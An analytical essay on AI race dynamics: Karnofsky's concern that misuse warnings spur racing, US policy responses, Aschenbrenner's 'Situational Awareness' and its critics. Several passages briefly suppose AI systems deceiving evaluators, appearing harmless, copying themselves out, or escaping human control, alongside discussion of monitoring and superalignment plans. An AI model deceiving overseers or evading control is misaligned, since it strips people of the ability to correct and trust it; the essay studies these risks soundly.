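Karnofsky's 2023 Cold Takes post about spreading messages explains the failure through a story about a friend. You want your friend to care about the risks of AI, so you need to get across that AI could become enormously powerful and important within your lifetimes, and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. Your friend won't care about the danger without believing the first claim, so you begin there.

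That claim is also much easier to understand. Your friend accepts it before you have properly explained the danger, announces that the right people or countries must build AI first, and goes to help them do it as fast as possible. Everything you said may have been true, but your friend acted on the first half of the argument before hearing the second, which would have changed what they did.

The friend in this story is well-meaning and enthusiastic, and nobody has to trick or pressure them into racing. The harm they do depends on who they are, because one more enthusiast changes the pace of AI very little, while a senior official with a budget could change it a lot.

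This is why Karnofsky worried most about how people in and around government would react, especially in national security. He thought government culture was obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and comparatively uninterested in dangers that threaten the whole world at once, such as pandemics. He summed up the reaction he feared as "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first". He recommended two works that tried to reason with such readers, including *Killer Apps* (2019) from CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on defence. Its argument is that falling behind competitors is not the real danger to each country, and that the story of an AI arms race adds new risks.

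Karnofsky would rather people did not spread two kinds of message in isolation. The first is the general message that powerful AI is important and may come soon. The second is that AI is dangerous, with little explanation of how or with a focus on risks that are easy to understand. He did not name misuse here, but a warning that terrorists could use AI to make a pathogen seems to belong in the second group, because it is easy to understand and does not suggest that the AI might turn against the people who built it.

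His second objection to vague or easy warnings was that people who understand the danger poorly may relax too early, once visible problems become less common. He feared that further training would teach AI systems to look harmless without making them so, and that the public would conclude that AI safety had been solved. A misuse warning could lead to the same mistake. An official who thinks AI's main danger is bioweapons may feel reassured when a company shows that its model refuses to help make them, though the refusal is no evidence of what the model would do if it had goals of its own.

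Karnofsky preferred the message that misaligned AI could end up in conflict with all of humanity, including its makers. This gives listeners a reason to go slowly and work with others, because building such an AI first would not protect them. The TIME essay about a race that the AI might win makes this kind of argument. Karnofsky admitted that many audiences find the message too much like science fiction, so he wanted communicators to explain how training could produce dangerous goals or deception. He also hoped people would spread the idea that developers must show their systems are safe before deploying them.

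He called it tempting to give up on spreading messages but thought people could do better, preferably through long relationships with listeners instead of posts meant to go viral. He also disagreed with those who say that raising awareness has done more harm than good by attracting investment. He thought that without those efforts the world might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would be prepared for it.

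He had followed some of this advice himself. He explains in a footnote that he called his blog series "the most important century" partly because he thought that time frame would excite the people he wanted to reach more than the people he worried about. He raised misalignment before discussing how soon AI might come, ended the series by arguing against being too eager to act, and accepted podcast invitations without seeking them out. This was strategic emphasis in the order, tone and reach of his claims, but he disclosed it to his readers and did not hide how he ranked the risks.

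The weakest part of the story is the evidence, since Karnofsky gave no examples of the cases he had seen. Through his grant-making he had probably met more people who reacted to such arguments than most writers on the subject had. But nobody else can check whether his cases involved a warning about misuse, a general claim about AI's power, or people who had planned to build AI anyway. He also did not say how many listeners became more careful after hearing the same arguments. The founding of OpenAI resembles the story in some ways, though he did not cite it.

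### Washington turns to misuse

The easy-to-understand danger reached Congress in July 2023, when Dario Amodei, who by then ran the AI company Anthropic, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on how to regulate AI, together with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), Amodei explains that some steps in making biological weapons need knowledge people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI could help unskilled attackers past those steps. According to the *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he extrapolated from existing systems and saw a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply all the missing pieces within two to three years. He said that Anthropic had briefed American officials on its findings,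 and that all of them found the results disquieting.

Amodei's warnings included misalignment. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here*, a law firm summary, describes how he sorted the risks by time, starting with bias and misinformation in the short term, then misuse, then threats to humanity such as autonomous AI. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that he called misuse the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". Yet Reuters found that senators of both parties concentrated on biological attack. That fits Karnofsky's expectation about which dangers people take in, although one news report is weak evidence of what a committee remembered.

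Amodei's recommendations also fit part of the fear. He first asked the United States to secure its AI supply chain, from chips to finished models, both to keep its lead and to keep the technology away from bad actors. But a country can protect a lead by denying chips to others, without building any faster itself. He then recommended a system for testing and auditing powerful new models, and told the senators that private action would not be enough.

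*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns about both misuse and racing, giving each its own section. The misuse section describes a hoped-for world where no small group could use AI to cause a catastrophe. It also calls for strong checks on whoever controls AI, with monitoring kept to the minimum needed and never used against dissent. The racing section compares AI to the nuclear arms race, in which countries acted in their short-term interest and left everyone worse off. A reader of both sections would find it hard to conclude that the way to prevent misuse is to build AI first.

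President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to require companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models" to report regularly on how they trained them. According to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the order defined these as broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The law firm thought it was still unclear how the government would decide which models qualified.

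In terms of securitization theory, officials described a security threat and invoked a special power, but only to make companies share information.

The companies also wrote rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both name dangerous abilities, including helping with biological weapons and acting autonomously, and promise stronger safeguards as models approach them. Karnofsky had hoped for something similar when he wrote about spreading messages. He imagined that leading companies would commit to audits first, newer companies would feel pressure to do the same, and governments would eventually enforce the standards.

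### Did the warnings bring restraint?

One reply to the fear that misuse warnings cause races is that officials and companies, on hearing that bad actors might use AI to kill people, responded with testing, reporting and better security. An alignment pessimist should welcome some of this too. The government learns from a report on a planned training run that a powerful system is coming, whether the danger comes from terrorists or from the system itself. A company that protects its model from thieves is also better placed to notice if the model tries to copy itself elsewhere.

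It is harder to show that the warnings caused the measures. Biden's officials were also concerned about misinformation, ethics and jobs. Anthropic wrote its own policy and was also among the most vocal in warning about biological weapons, so its behaviour doesn't show how a sceptical listener responds. Still, the rules suggest some influence, because both the order and the company policies single out models by the harm they could help people do.

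The misuse warnings of 2023 are even harder to blame for the rivalry with China, since most of it came before them. Transformer reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting American companies could let Chinese ones get ahead. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. In October 2022, nine months before Amodei's testimony, the US government imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips.

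According to Transformer, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, important members of the administration grew more worried about AGI, and Washington policy circles took up the ideas that it was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Publicly, the administration talked about safety and many other concerns. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Axios reporters later wrote that officials were "unusually blunt" in private that they calculated every move to keep China from winning. Officials seem to have absorbed the first kind of message Karnofsky considered risky, that AI is hugely important and coming soon, and it frightened them without the need for warnings about bioweapons.

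Some of the people involved in the chip controls came from catastrophic-risk research. Transformer, citing a report by the magazine *Wired*, traces the controls partly to officials including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. It also says that two think tanks that appear to have shaped the administration's views, CSET and RAND, had funding from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky ran. This may be the closest thing on the public record to the cases Karnofsky wouldn't describe. But Matheny knew the dangers well, unlike the friend who heard only half the argument. People who understood both halves could still choose chip controls, perhaps to slow a rival without speeding up their own side. The article's author was writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, a long-standing critic of race rhetoric, and Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

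The restraint did not last. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the rescission in its legal background. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models had already argued that the bill would let China take the lead.

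In both cases, talk of a race helped defeat safeguards meant to reduce misuse. This is nearly the reverse of what alignment pessimists fear, and it weakens the case for silence, because keeping quiet about bioweapons would not have removed the argument about China. But it also makes the reply less reassuring to alignment pessimists, since an audience that already believes in a race may accept testing and reporting for a while, then drop them when they seem to take too much time.

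### Karnofsky's view in 2025

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. That July he discussed the race at length with Rob Wiblin in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. He had a strong personal interest in the subject because his wife had co-founded Anthropic and was its president.

Wiblin asked Karnofsky about the common view that the AI race is a coordination problem, in which every company would like to slow down but feels forced to keep up with the others. Karnofsky said this explained almost nothing. He argued that too many of the people building AI don't believe in the risks, don't care about them, or would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of enormous success. He said that if Anthropic dropped out, its competitors would be delighted and find it easier to recruit. Even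 if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly, and he thought the overall result would be bad.

His claim may be too strong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that fear of a rival's advantage could push otherwise responsible people to cut corners. It adds that regulation can sometimes stop such a race to the bottom within one country, but that this is much harder between countries. Some developers could be racing reluctantly and others eagerly. Karnofsky said the only way to be really safe was to escape the race by making everyone follow the same rules, and he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

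On China, he said that keeping an American lead in AI was a "legit" goal, because he favoured democratic government and because a country with a big lead might find it easier to strike a deal. If two countries were evenly matched, one of them could break the deal and win. But he did not want a lead that the United States would use to "crush everyone". He wondered whether it would be easier for countries to agree to get through the transition without big changes in the balance of power.

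This changes the emphasis of his earlier view more than its substance. In 2021 he had given weight to both frames and mentioned the argument that a country might hurry to gain a lead and then use it to be careful. His expectations of what individual restraint could achieve changed more. His earlier advice included discouraging investment and asking laboratories to think hard before scaling up their research, but in 2025 he defended working for a company that tries to stay at the frontier. The friend in his 2023 story, however, was already an enthusiast who wanted the right side to win, so the story fits his later description of the race fairly well.

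If his later view is right and most developers are racing because they want to, a warning about terrorists misusing AI probably does little to speed them up. It might still influence a government that hasn't yet decided to race, which is the case that worried him in 2023.

By 2025 Karnofsky thought that nearly anything in the field of AI could have unintended bad effects. He gave the example of alignment research, which might create a false sense of security or help a malicious group control its AI. He also discussed misuse openly. Wiblin said the newest models seemed to give amateurs some help towards making biological weapons, though probably not enough for most of them to succeed, and that at least OpenAI and Anthropic had added safeguards. Wiblin suspected these safeguards were why Anthropic's model Claude had refused to answer his question about face masks. Karnofsky called AI-assisted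 bioweapons "pretty high-ranking" among his concerns, but he put concentration of power first, whether the power ended up with AI systems or with malicious people.

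## June 2024: the case for a government AGI project in "Situational Awareness"

Karnofsky worried about people who tell American officials that AI is so important that their country must build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) made that case publicly and at length in *Situational Awareness*. He had spent the previous year on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Unlike the friend in Karnofsky's story, he knew the whole argument about the danger, and he still concluded that the United States had to win.

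According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), the series was about 50,000 words long and relied heavily on speculation. By then, Aschenbrenner had founded an AGI-focused investment firm, which gave him a financial interest in the boom he predicted.

The argument in "Situational Awareness" has five steps. AGI is plausible by 2027. AI systems that can do AI research will then, perhaps within a year, produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Superintelligence gives whoever has it a decisive military advantage. American AI companies can't keep their work out of Chinese hands. The US government therefore will, and should, take charge of building superintelligence.

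### From GPT-4 to superintelligence

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly threefold, and that better training methods add about as much again. Over the four years after GPT-4 came out in 2023, each trend multiplies progress by about 100:

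computing power × better methods = 100 × 100 = 10,000

His headline figure is a factor of 100,000, which he thinks would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The extra factor of ten requires either methods that improve faster than the trend or a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He calls such a cluster plausible but is more confident about one costing tens of billions. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", such as giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step, which would turn a chatbot into something like a remote employee.

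He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and admits that such comparisons are flawed. He concludes from these trends that by 2027 a model may well be able to do the work of an AI researcher. He takes seriously the problem that developers were running out of internet text to train on, but expects them to find ways around it, partly because people in the industry seemed confident.

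The next step, in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, is to set those models to work on AI research. He estimates that companies will have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, soon at ten times human speed or more. He expects about a million times more research effort to make progress only ten times faster, because researchers have to test their ideas with experiments, and the chips for experiments will still be scarce. Even so, that would fit a decade of improvements in methods into a year. He allows for a delay of a couple of years if the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate, with superintelligence arriving by the end of the decade.

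### A weapon the companies cannot guard

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that superintelligence would decide wars is the Gulf War, which he discusses in *The Free World Must Prevail*. The American-led coalition, with a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31. He argues that if superintelligence compresses a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and a lead of months might be enough.

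But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, and a country that could still retaliate with them could not be beaten the way Iraq was. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence could find hidden submarines, build swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and produce thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. The Gulf War is not evidence for these claims.

He thought China was behind in 2024 but could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its AI secrets. He expected power, more than chips, to limit the largest training clusters, and in the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he says that spies can copy a finished model's weights, but that the methods for building the next model are even more exposed because thousands of employees know them and talk about them at parties.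 He thought those methods could be worth as much as a tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing power, and predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months.

Aschenbrenner thought Google DeepMind might have the best security of any AI laboratory, yet it rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offered some chance against the most capable states. An unnamed expert told him that even if a company made an all-out effort, China could probably still steal the finished model if that were its top priority. The expert estimated that only something like a government project could cut the chance of theft below 10%.

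Aschenbrenner uses the atomic bomb to illustrate the value of secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite could be used in a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year a German physicist measured graphite incorrectly, and the German project, with no published result to correct the mistake, turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner believes that this doomed the German effort.

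### The Project

He concludes in *IV. The Project* that around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington will turn sombre, and officials will start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. By some point between late 2026 and 2028, the leading companies will have "voluntarily" merged their efforts, Congress will have provided trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers will have moved to a secure site. He allows that the government might employ the researchers directly, but he expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The government would still command the work, so this would be partial nationalization.

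He expected "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" of AI to help persuade officials, and his first example is a system that helps novices make biological weapons. He thought officials would conclude that AI is a decisive military technology. Alignment pessimists fear that misuse warnings will provoke this reaction, but he thought the government's response was necessary. He also expected a stock-market boom, a growing consensus among scientists, and above all the discovery that Chinese spies had got inside the companies to move Washington, so on his account the government would probably have acted even without the bioweapons demonstration.

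Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast that the project will happen whether people like it or not. But he also calls it the only sane option and thinks it should begin early. Besides security, he argues that competing companies might rush past safety problems, and that a government could make them slow down together. He also worries that the head of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, which he compares to Elon Musk commanding the nuclear arsenal. He trusts courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders to restrain a government project. Yet he warns elsewhere that a robotic army would free a dictator from the risk of a coup. By the same reasoning, an American president with such an army would not need the generals' cooperation.

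### AGI realism and the case against a pause

In *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner rejects two groups. He credits the "doomers" with foresight but thinks their ideas have lost touch with how AI actually developed. The "e/accs", short for effective accelerationists, want AI built as fast as possible, and he thinks they avoid the dangers by not really believing in AGI. He calls his alternative AGI realism, and it has three tenets:

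- Superintelligence is a matter of national security.
- America must lead.
- "We need to not screw it up", because AI could escape human control and people could use it to destroy each other.

He rejects a pause mainly because of the second tenet. He expects China would continue if America stopped, and that liberty would not survive China's leader, Xi Jinping, getting AGI first. He thinks a treaty between the two is "fanciful". Any government that understands AGI well enough to fear it also understands that a lag of a few months could become permanent. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other already was.

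Aschenbrenner argues that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. If both had agreed to keep none, a secret programme could have given one side enormous power, and he thinks a ban on superintelligence would carry the same risk. His own forecasts leave some room for doubt about this comparison, because a cluster using 100 gigawatts of power would be hard to hide. But stolen models and better methods might allow a smaller, secret programme to succeed.

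Aschenbrenner does want an agreement with China and other adversaries later. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer them a share of the technology's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

### Why the length of the lead matters

Aschenbrenner can accept a race because he thinks alignment is solvable. In *IIIc. Superalignment* he explains that developers mostly steer current models by having people rate their answers and training the models to produce more of what the raters like. This stops working when a model does things its raters can't judge. If a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a language it invented, nobody can tell whether the code has a security hole.

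He expects developers to manage alignment in two stages. They would first align systems somewhat smarter than people, using AI assistants that help human raters find faults, tests that detect when a model is lying, and a model's tendency to apply what it learned on easy problems to hard ones. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had tested this last idea by using a small model to supervise a larger one. The larger model performed better than its supervisor, but not at its full ability. In the second stage, developers would use millions of copies of the trusted systems to work out how to align much smarter ones. They would also keep the models on isolated computers, watch them closely and remove dangerous knowledge of biology from their training.

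He calls this plan "muddling through" and says it is, in a sense, a terrible plan. He fears that if AI goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman in less than a year, developers will have little time to notice that a method has failed, and the first serious failure could be catastrophic.

The lead would give them that time. Aschenbrenner's example is an extra six months for alignment research in the middle of the transition. That would use up a quarter of a two-year lead or half of a one-year lead. A developer with a two-month lead would fall four months behind if it stopped for six, so it probably wouldn't stop. On his assumptions, safety therefore requires a long lead.

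The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this, but in that model, halving the enmity between rivals improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Aschenbrenner focuses almost entirely on the lead. His description of what China would do with superintelligence makes losing sound almost as bad as extinction, which would push enmity close to its maximum.

His dates also make the lead look fragile. If the key secrets leak within two years of June 2024, they will be out by mid-2026, around the time he expects the US government to start taking AGI seriously. He says the companies must tighten security immediately, but he also thinks they can't stop a determined state without government help.

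### The bad actors in the argument

Aschenbrenner says that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and unforeseen dangers, and he thinks superintelligence might let authoritarians rule for billions of years.

| Bad actor | What he fears | What it adds to his argument | Is it misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
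| A rival state that wins the race | Conquest abroad and permanent dictatorship at home | America must lead and can't pause | Yes, if misuse includes governments using their own AI |
| A rival state that steals the model | The American lead vanishes and both sides race without precautions | Private companies can't be left in charge | The theft isn't, but it could lead to misuse or misalignment |
| Rogue states and terrorists | Cheap new weapons, especially biological ones | Secrecy, and limits on who may have superintelligence | Yes, in the ordinary sense |
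| A company's chief or an employee | A seizure of power at home | Government should hold the chain of command | Yes |

The essay's case for hurrying depends on China. If every terrorist group disappeared, America would still have to beat China to superintelligence and would still need the government's help to protect its secrets. If China were harmless, North Korea might still steal a model and use it to design a pathogen, but the government could respond to that threat by forcing companies to guard their models and letting them slow down or stop while they did so.

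"Misuse" is therefore a poor name for most of the fears behind the essays. It fits a dictator who uses obedient AI to crush dissent, although Shah and colleagues' narrower definition would exclude him. It fits the theft scenario badly, because Aschenbrenner's fear there is partly that China would skip safety precautions and force the United States to do the same, which would probably result in misalignment. The main argument of *Situational Awareness* would have been the same if an alignment pessimist had kept quiet about bioweapons.

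### What an alignment pessimist rejects

A pessimist can accept every other step of the argument and still reject the conclusion by denying that anyone could align superintelligence in the time a lead would provide. The AI would then end up in control, and a Chinese dictator couldn't use it to rule forever because it wouldn't obey him. On this view, a two-year lead helps a country only if it uses the time to halt development. The pessimist can still accept some of Aschenbrenner's recommendations, because protecting models from theft would reduce the number of people able to cause the catastrophe and make a halt easier to enforce.

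His argument against a treaty also changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values controlling superintelligence at 1, a world where nobody builds it at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. Let *p* be the chance that whoever builds it keeps control. If the government trusts its rival to respect a halt, cheating is worth *p* and keeping the agreement is worth 0.5. The government will therefore cheat if it puts *p* at 0.9 but not if it puts *p* at 0.05.

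The result is different if the government is sure that its rival will cheat and thinks a rival's victory no better than extinction. Keeping the agreement is then worth nothing, while joining the race with an even chance of finishing first is worth *p*/2. That is 0.45 for the optimist and 0.025 for the pessimist, so both race. Even governments convinced that alignment is very hard would keep a treaty only if they could also check that the other side was complying, or believed that a rival's victory would be better than extinction. Aschenbrenner's warnings about dictators weaken that belief.

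Aschenbrenner's case is stronger for someone who thinks alignment is hard but solvable with time, provided the government would spend its lead on safety. He did not promise that it would. He wasn't confident that a government project would be competent, and said only that the companies seemed worse. People who replied to the essays in 2024 pressed him on this and on whether predicting a race helps cause one.

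### How the forecasts stood in 2026

In a personal blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the predictions with events up to 21 May 2026. Dubach found that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts examined had come true, gained supporting evidence or were on course. Aschenbrenner had expected that by 2025 or 2026 AI would bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and would outdo people with doctorates at solving problems. He expected clusters costing over $100 billion, and AI agents that widely automate software engineering, in 2027 or 2028. Dubach's summary is somewhat generous, because it counts forecasts whose dates hadn't arrived. The most important forecasts, AGI by 2027 and superintelligence by 2030, were still open in October 2026.

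The forecasts about government had done much worse. By May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition to build superintelligence. The government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. It had also loosened export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner had called the controls on chips "incredibly prescient" and wanted the government to go much further.

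Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or beyond. Aschenbrenner had also predicted a slow start. He expected Washington to act as it did with Covid, which it ignored for weeks before shutting down the country and spending trillions. The earliest date he gave for the project was late 2026, so the lack of one by May is weak evidence against him. Looser export controls are stronger evidence, because a government that believed a lead of months could decide the next war would be unlikely to make it easier for its rival to buy chips.

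The forecast period for Chinese theft had ended by June 2026, but public evidence can't easily show whether the forecast was right. Successful spying leaves few traces, and a Chinese company with a strong model may have developed the methods itself.

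## 2024: the replies to "Situational Awareness"

*Situational Awareness* drew long replies from people who took its forecasts seriously. Some thought that by calling superintelligence a matter of national survival, Aschenbrenner was helping to start the race he predicted. Alignment pessimists mainly objected that the United States could not win such a race, because nobody would be able to control the resulting superintelligence.

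### Describing a race or starting one

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, a long post published in July 2024, the pseudonymous forum writer GideonF applied securitization theory to the essays. Aschenbrenner had presented the government project mainly as a forecast, but GideonF called the essays performative, meaning they help bring about the situation they are meant to describe. For example, an official who reads that America is in an existential race with China may order a crash programme, and the essays would then have helped make the forecast come true.

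The theory supports this because it holds that people make a danger a security matter by how they talk about it. GideonF gives the example of a coal plant whose pollution kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. If a missile from the plant's country killed five people there, bombing the launch site would seem a real option, so the number of deaths doesn't determine which danger calls for force.

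His evidence that Aschenbrenner was turning AI into this kind of danger is the text's wording. In about 50,000 words, he counted 31 uses of "national security", six of "humanity" and seven of "existential". Three of the uses of "existential" referred to a race with China, and only one clearly referred to the risk that AGI poses to everyone.

These counts give a fair idea of the emphasis, but they miss a lot. Aschenbrenner discussed losing control of AI at length in his chapter on superalignment, and a writer can do that without using the word "humanity". GideonF also quoted Aschenbrenner's remark that the scenario that most kept him up at night was China, or another adversary, stealing a model that could automate AI research, and took this as proof that the threat in the essays is China and not AI. But Aschenbrenner feared the theft partly because both sides would then rush past safety.

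GideonF also said that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause with little more than the phrase "clearly not the way". This overlooks Aschenbrenner's brief argument that both sides would be tempted to cheat on a treaty. Another reader put the whole discussion of international cooperation at about 140 words in a 160-page document.

The second part of the critique is that if AGI turned out to cost ten or a hundred times more than Aschenbrenner expected, only a government that put it above most other goals would pay for it. In that case, AGI might take much longer without the alarm, and governments would give up little by pausing. So far this looks wrong. According to Dubach's comparison of the forecasts with events, most of the infrastructure predictions were holding up by May 2026, although no government project existed. AI companies had therefore not needed official alarm to keep building.

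### Sears on threats to humanity

GideonF took his history from Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations. Sears defended his dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), and died in a fire the following March. He asked why states so often fail to act against dangers that could destroy civilization. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints his abstract, where he names agreement or rivalry among the great powers as the central factor. No world government can act for humanity, so the great powers together decide whether anyone acts.

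Sears described two ways of presenting such a danger. One, which he called humanity securitization, treats the technology as a threat to everybody, and the natural response is for all states to accept limits. The other, national securitization, treats the rival as the threat, and the natural response is to get more of the technology. He named three things that affect which one prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups can influence the government, and what leaders believe about the threat. National securitization prevails when leaders fear the rival country more than the catastrophe.

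Sears studied three cases in depth: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. GideonF lists seven others: nuclear proliferation, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, nuclear winter, the ozone hole, global warming, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. For Sears, a failure occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents a danger as a threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do too little to protect people. GideonF counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes.

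### The Baruch Plan

In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to prevent destructive uses of atomic energy and eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals. Their declaration led to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, as the National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025) recounts. On 14 June 1946 the American representative, Bernard Baruch, appealed to the commission on behalf of all humanity, saying that it had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) opens with this quotation.

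He proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of atomic work, beginning with uranium mines, and inspect the rest. It would punish countries that cheated, and no great power could veto the punishment. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The Soviet Union wanted to ban bombs and destroy the existing ones first, then set up controls.

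Each plan would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. By the end of 1946 the talks were deadlocked, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

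GideonF, following Sears, sees this as a victory of national thinking over humanity-wide thinking. He adds that the physicists who wanted controls, such as Leo Szilard and Robert Oppenheimer, began campaigning when they had already lost much of their influence. But even two governments that put humanity before the nation could have deadlocked over who would disarm first if neither trusted the other to keep its side of the bargain.

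He also sees reason for hope, because nobody has built superintelligence and so no country would have to give it up. Two governments unsure of winning might both prefer to leave it unbuilt. The Baruch Plan took only about a year to draw up and negotiate, so time might not be as short as people assume.

A large American lead would remove much of this advantage. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to make China an offer from a winning position. Baruch made a similar offer when the United States was the only country with the bomb, and the Soviet Union turned it down. Aschenbrenner could answer that the bomb did not let Americans stop Soviet physicists from building another, whereas superintelligence might let its owner stop anyone from catching up.

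GideonF thought that answer created a danger Aschenbrenner had overlooked. If superintelligence can defeat nuclear deterrence, a government that sees its rival about to get it has a reason to attack first. The United States would be safe from such an attack only if China did not understand what was happening, but then China wouldn't be racing, and much of Aschenbrenner's reason for hurrying would disappear. GideonF says that war is the usual outcome in *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act out the development of advanced AI.

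### Biological weapons, a partial success

Of these cases, the Biological Weapons Convention is the best evidence that rivals can give up a weapon. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme before any treaty required it. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the convention, which bans developing or keeping such weapons.

National interest explains much of the US decision to give up germ weapons just as well as concern for humanity does. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and germ weapons were unpredictable in battle and cheap enough for much weaker countries to copy, so it was better off in a world without them. Fear that others would misuse the technology was a reason for restraint, whereas people expect warnings about AI misuse to fuel a race. But the United States lost little by giving up germ weapons, while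 giving up advanced AI would mean losing a technology with enormous commercial value.

The treaty also did not end the danger. It had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union then ran a huge secret programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The case is a much less certain success when judged by what Soviet laboratories did rather than by what governments signed. Secret cheating is also Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty on superintelligence.

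### Racing against nobody

Alarm about a rival can lead people to race even when the rival is far behind or has stopped. GideonF cites work by the researchers Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl on two American examples. Belfield has also described this history through the careers of Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg.

Szilard had fled the Nazis and feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt of this. In 1942 German officials decided against an all-out effort to make a bomb during the war, just as the United States was beginning one. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that the Germans were nowhere near success, but the Manhattan Project carried on. In the summer of 1945 Szilard petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving it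 a chance to accept them.

Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 he learned that the Soviets had four, about a tenth of the American number.

Szilard's warning was reasonable in 1939, since he could not know how the German project would go. The trouble came later, when the Manhattan Project continued after the reason for hurrying had gone. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on the government noticing that it is ahead and using its lead to work on safety. GideonF doubted that the government would do this once it had come to see AI as a matter of survival. He thought officials would first have to stop treating AI as a national security emergency, after years of treating it as one to get the lead.

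AI differs from these cases because Chinese companies publish many of their models, so outsiders can roughly judge how far behind those companies are, but this doesn't work for a secret government project. Altman's reported 2017 claim to intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is a small example of the same problem.

### How much the history proves

Ten cases is a very small sample, and the cases aren't independent. Four concern nuclear weapons or their effects, two concern the climate, and the outcome for AI is unknown. Rivalry over weapons also explains little about the loss of biodiversity, where governments had other reasons to do nothing, such as cost.

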